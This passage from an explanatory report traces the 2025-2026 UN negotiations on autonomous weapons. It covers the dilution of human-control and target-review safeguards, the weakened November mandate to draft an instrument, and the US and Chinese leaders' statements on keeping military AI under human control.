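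The draft asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in place of meaningful human control. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of human involvement to differ between, for example, a ship's missile defenses in open sea and a drone over a town. It also leaves open when that involvement must happen. Varella (2025) records in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the chair asked at a consultation in May 2025 whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, a commander's limits on place, time and type of target may be enough to meet the requirement.

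Parts of the draft called for much more than a person's presence. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed measures to give users a working understanding of the system. According to its account of the March session, the campaign also welcomed a provision that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and commented on a reference to a "chain of human command and control." In January, the drafters had replaced "user" with "operator," according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. That change could reduce the number of people with duties, because a commander who orders an attack uses a weapon without necessarily operating it.

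The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, after major cuts. According to Xinhua's summary of the *Washington Post*'s account, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on the last day, in a closed session with the UN's cameras off. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deleted passages had required weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and humans to review targets selected by AI before a strike. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) also reports that the human review requirement was cut.

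The review requirement was the most relevant to the farm truck. Under it, a person would have had to be present before the strike, though a ten-second glance might have been enough. Predictability and reliability also matter, because a commander can't foresee the effects of a weapon that lacks them.

In den Bosch presented the report a week later and spoke of a requirement for "control and human judgment," according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch added that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. By this description, the report requires knowledge and some form of control, but not a fixed amount of time or a person watching each attack. Before the report was adopted, Turkey said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not demand constant direct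 control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Austria also complained about the late deletions and wanted negotiations to begin.

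The negotiations did not begin. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia and the United States resisted, and the majority made repeated concessions to keep them on board. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

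JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft this instrument, and that governments will decide afterward whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward," while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

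The November decision sets no standard for human involvement. Armies must still follow the existing law of war, which includes, for states that accept it, a duty to verify targets. No treaty written specifically for autonomous weapons binds them.

### What the US and China said in November

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. ("SI," for "super intelligence," is the Trump administration's name for AI.) No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke,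 December 2026).

Bessent's wording requires only that a person be present, so the operator who accepted the truck's label in ten seconds would satisfy it. "Under human control" sounds stricter, since control implies some means of intervening, but it applies to AI in general and does not specify how much time or information the person should have. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. For that decision, it is at least clear who the human would be.
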